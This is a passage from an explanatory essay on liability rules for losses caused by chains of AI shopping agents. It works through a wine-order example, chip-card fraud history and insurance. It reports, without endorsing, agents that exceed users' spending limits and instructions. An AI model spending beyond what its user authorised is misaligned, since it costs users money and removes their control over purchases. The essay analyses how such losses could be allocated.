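| Joint liability, with later contribution | Shop $48, C $48 | A $11, B $66, C $33 | Shop $30, C $90 | A $27.50, C $82.50 |
| Each pays only its share of the fault | Shop $48, C $48 | A $11, B $66, C $33 | Shop $30, C $90 | Ana $66, A $11, C $33 |
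| The party that could prevent the loss most cheaply pays | Shop $96 | B $110 | C $120 | Ana $110, unless the rule names a substitute |

*The user pays* is the cheapest rule to administer because nobody has to investigate. It also encourages Ana to set sensible limits and choose a good assistant. But she can't protect C's key or make the shop read a grant, and the companies that can do these things would save money by not doing them. US law rejected this approach for stolen cards decades ago.

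Under the rule *the first provider answers*, Ana deals with one company. A's provider pays her and then recovers what it can down the chain, much as a legal agent answers for a subagent. If B's provider has closed, A's provider can't pass on the loss. The rule suits the overspend poorly because the shop bears none of the loss even though it skipped the check.

*Joint liability* lets Ana recover the full $110 from any of the three providers. The one that pays then asks the others for their shares. If B's provider has closed, then under the table's assumptions, A's and C's providers divide its $66 in proportion to their own fault. Some courts would instead leave the $66 with whichever provider paid Ana. A provider with 10% of the fault could then bear most of the loss because it was the easiest to find.

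*Fault shares* look fairer, but Ana has to collect $11, $66 and $33 from three companies, and she bears the share of any company that can't pay. Someone also has to decide the percentages, and an hour of a lawyer's time would cost more than the wine.

Wagman favours deciding in advance who bears the loss, for example by assigning it to whoever could prevent it most cheaply. The overspend is the easiest case. If checking the limit costs the shop one cent per order and catches a $96 overspend once in 1,000 orders, the check prevents an average loss of 9.6 cents per order, so the shop should make it. A card network could write this into its rules so that nobody would have to argue about fault after each mistake.

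The loss from the wrong wine is harder to divide. Ana could have prevented it by reviewing the bottle before the purchase, B by passing on one more word, and C by asking a question. If one order in 50 goes wrong, checking with Ana saves an average of $2.20 per order, which is probably worth a few seconds of her time but not a long conversation. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the price and the task, so it is hard to write a rule in advance that covers every bad choice.

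At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). That rule would help with the $216 order. Whether it would help with the Sauternes depends on whose instructions count, because C stayed within the instructions B gave it.

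For small consumer purchases, a combination of rules looks better than any single one. The bank could refund Ana, then recover the money from the shop if the shop skipped a required check, or from C's provider if that provider lost the key. For bad choices, A's provider could pay up to a fixed amount and recover what it can from the others. Ana should still bear the loss if she approved the exact bottle based on an accurate description and later changed her mind.

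### What happened with chip cards

Wagman's main example of settling liability in advance is the US switch to chip cards. Thieves could easily copy the magnetic stripe on an older card, but chips were much harder to copy. Before October 2015, the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit copy in a shop. The card networks then moved that loss to whichever side hadn't adopted chips. If the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could only read the stripe, the shop paid.

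This seems to have reduced counterfeit fraud, the problem it targeted. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants with chip terminals was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. That figure leaves out merchants that hadn't upgraded, so it overstates the nationwide improvement.

But fraud also shifted from in-person to remote purchases. A Federal Reserve study found that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, including online fraud, rose from about $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, so total card fraud went up. A chip doesn't stop a thief who only has to type in a card number, but the chip rule can't explain all of the increase because online shopping was growing anyway.

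A similar rule for mandates would probably get most shops to check spending limits. It wouldn't make agents better at choosing what to buy, and thieves might concentrate on stealing agents' keys, because an order signed with a stolen key would pass the new checks.

The chip rule was also hard on some small businesses. A Florida grocery business and a liquor store sued the card networks in 2016, saying they had installed chip terminals but were still paying for fraud while they waited for the industry to certify the terminals. The networks gave petrol stations until 2021 because replacing pumps was expensive. If a network moved losses to shops that can't verify mandates, it would need to make sure a small wine shop could buy a working system before the deadline.

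### Small providers and insurance

The choice of rule could also affect which companies can sell agents. If the user always pays, a small provider has little to fear from lawsuits, but cautious customers may stick to famous brands that can afford voluntary refunds. If A's provider is liable for the failures of every provider below it, it will want partners that can repay it. It might demand insurance or a deposit from C's provider, or build its own wine agent and stop using C. Joint liability can be dangerous for a small company if its partners are insolvent, because it may have to pay their shares. Fault shares are the safest rule for small providers, because they never pay for anyone else's failure, but this leaves Ana with that risk.

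Insurance could help small companies compete under the stricter rules. Wagman argues that clear rules would create a market for it, since insurers can price a risk once they know who bears it. They also need to know how often agents fail and how much each failure costs, but little public data exists on either for chains of agents.

Suppose C's provider handles 10,000 orders a month and earns $1 on each. If it has to pay for a $110 mistake on one order in 500, it loses $2,200 of its $10,000 monthly earnings. That loss is substantial but predictable, and the company could cover it by charging a little more.

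If C holds 1,000 live grants of $120 each, however, a thief with a stolen key could spend up to $120,000, the provider's entire income for a year. A faulty update to B's software could also omit the colour from thousands of wine orders in one weekend. Insurers find such losses difficult because the claims arrive together, and an insurer that covers many agents built on the same AI model could face claims from all of them at once.

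In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer cover for losses from AI tools that perform badly. Since January 2026, however, US insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI claims from general business policies. C's provider would therefore have to check its policy for this exclusion. Even without it, the provider would probably need separate cover for customers' financial losses.

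An insurer could make the risk easier to cover by setting conditions, such as requiring grants to expire after one day instead of seven. If C received grants at a steady rate, it would then hold about 143 live grants at a time instead of 1,000. The most a thief could spend at once would fall from $120,000 to about $17,000, as long as the provider noticed the theft and replaced the key quickly.
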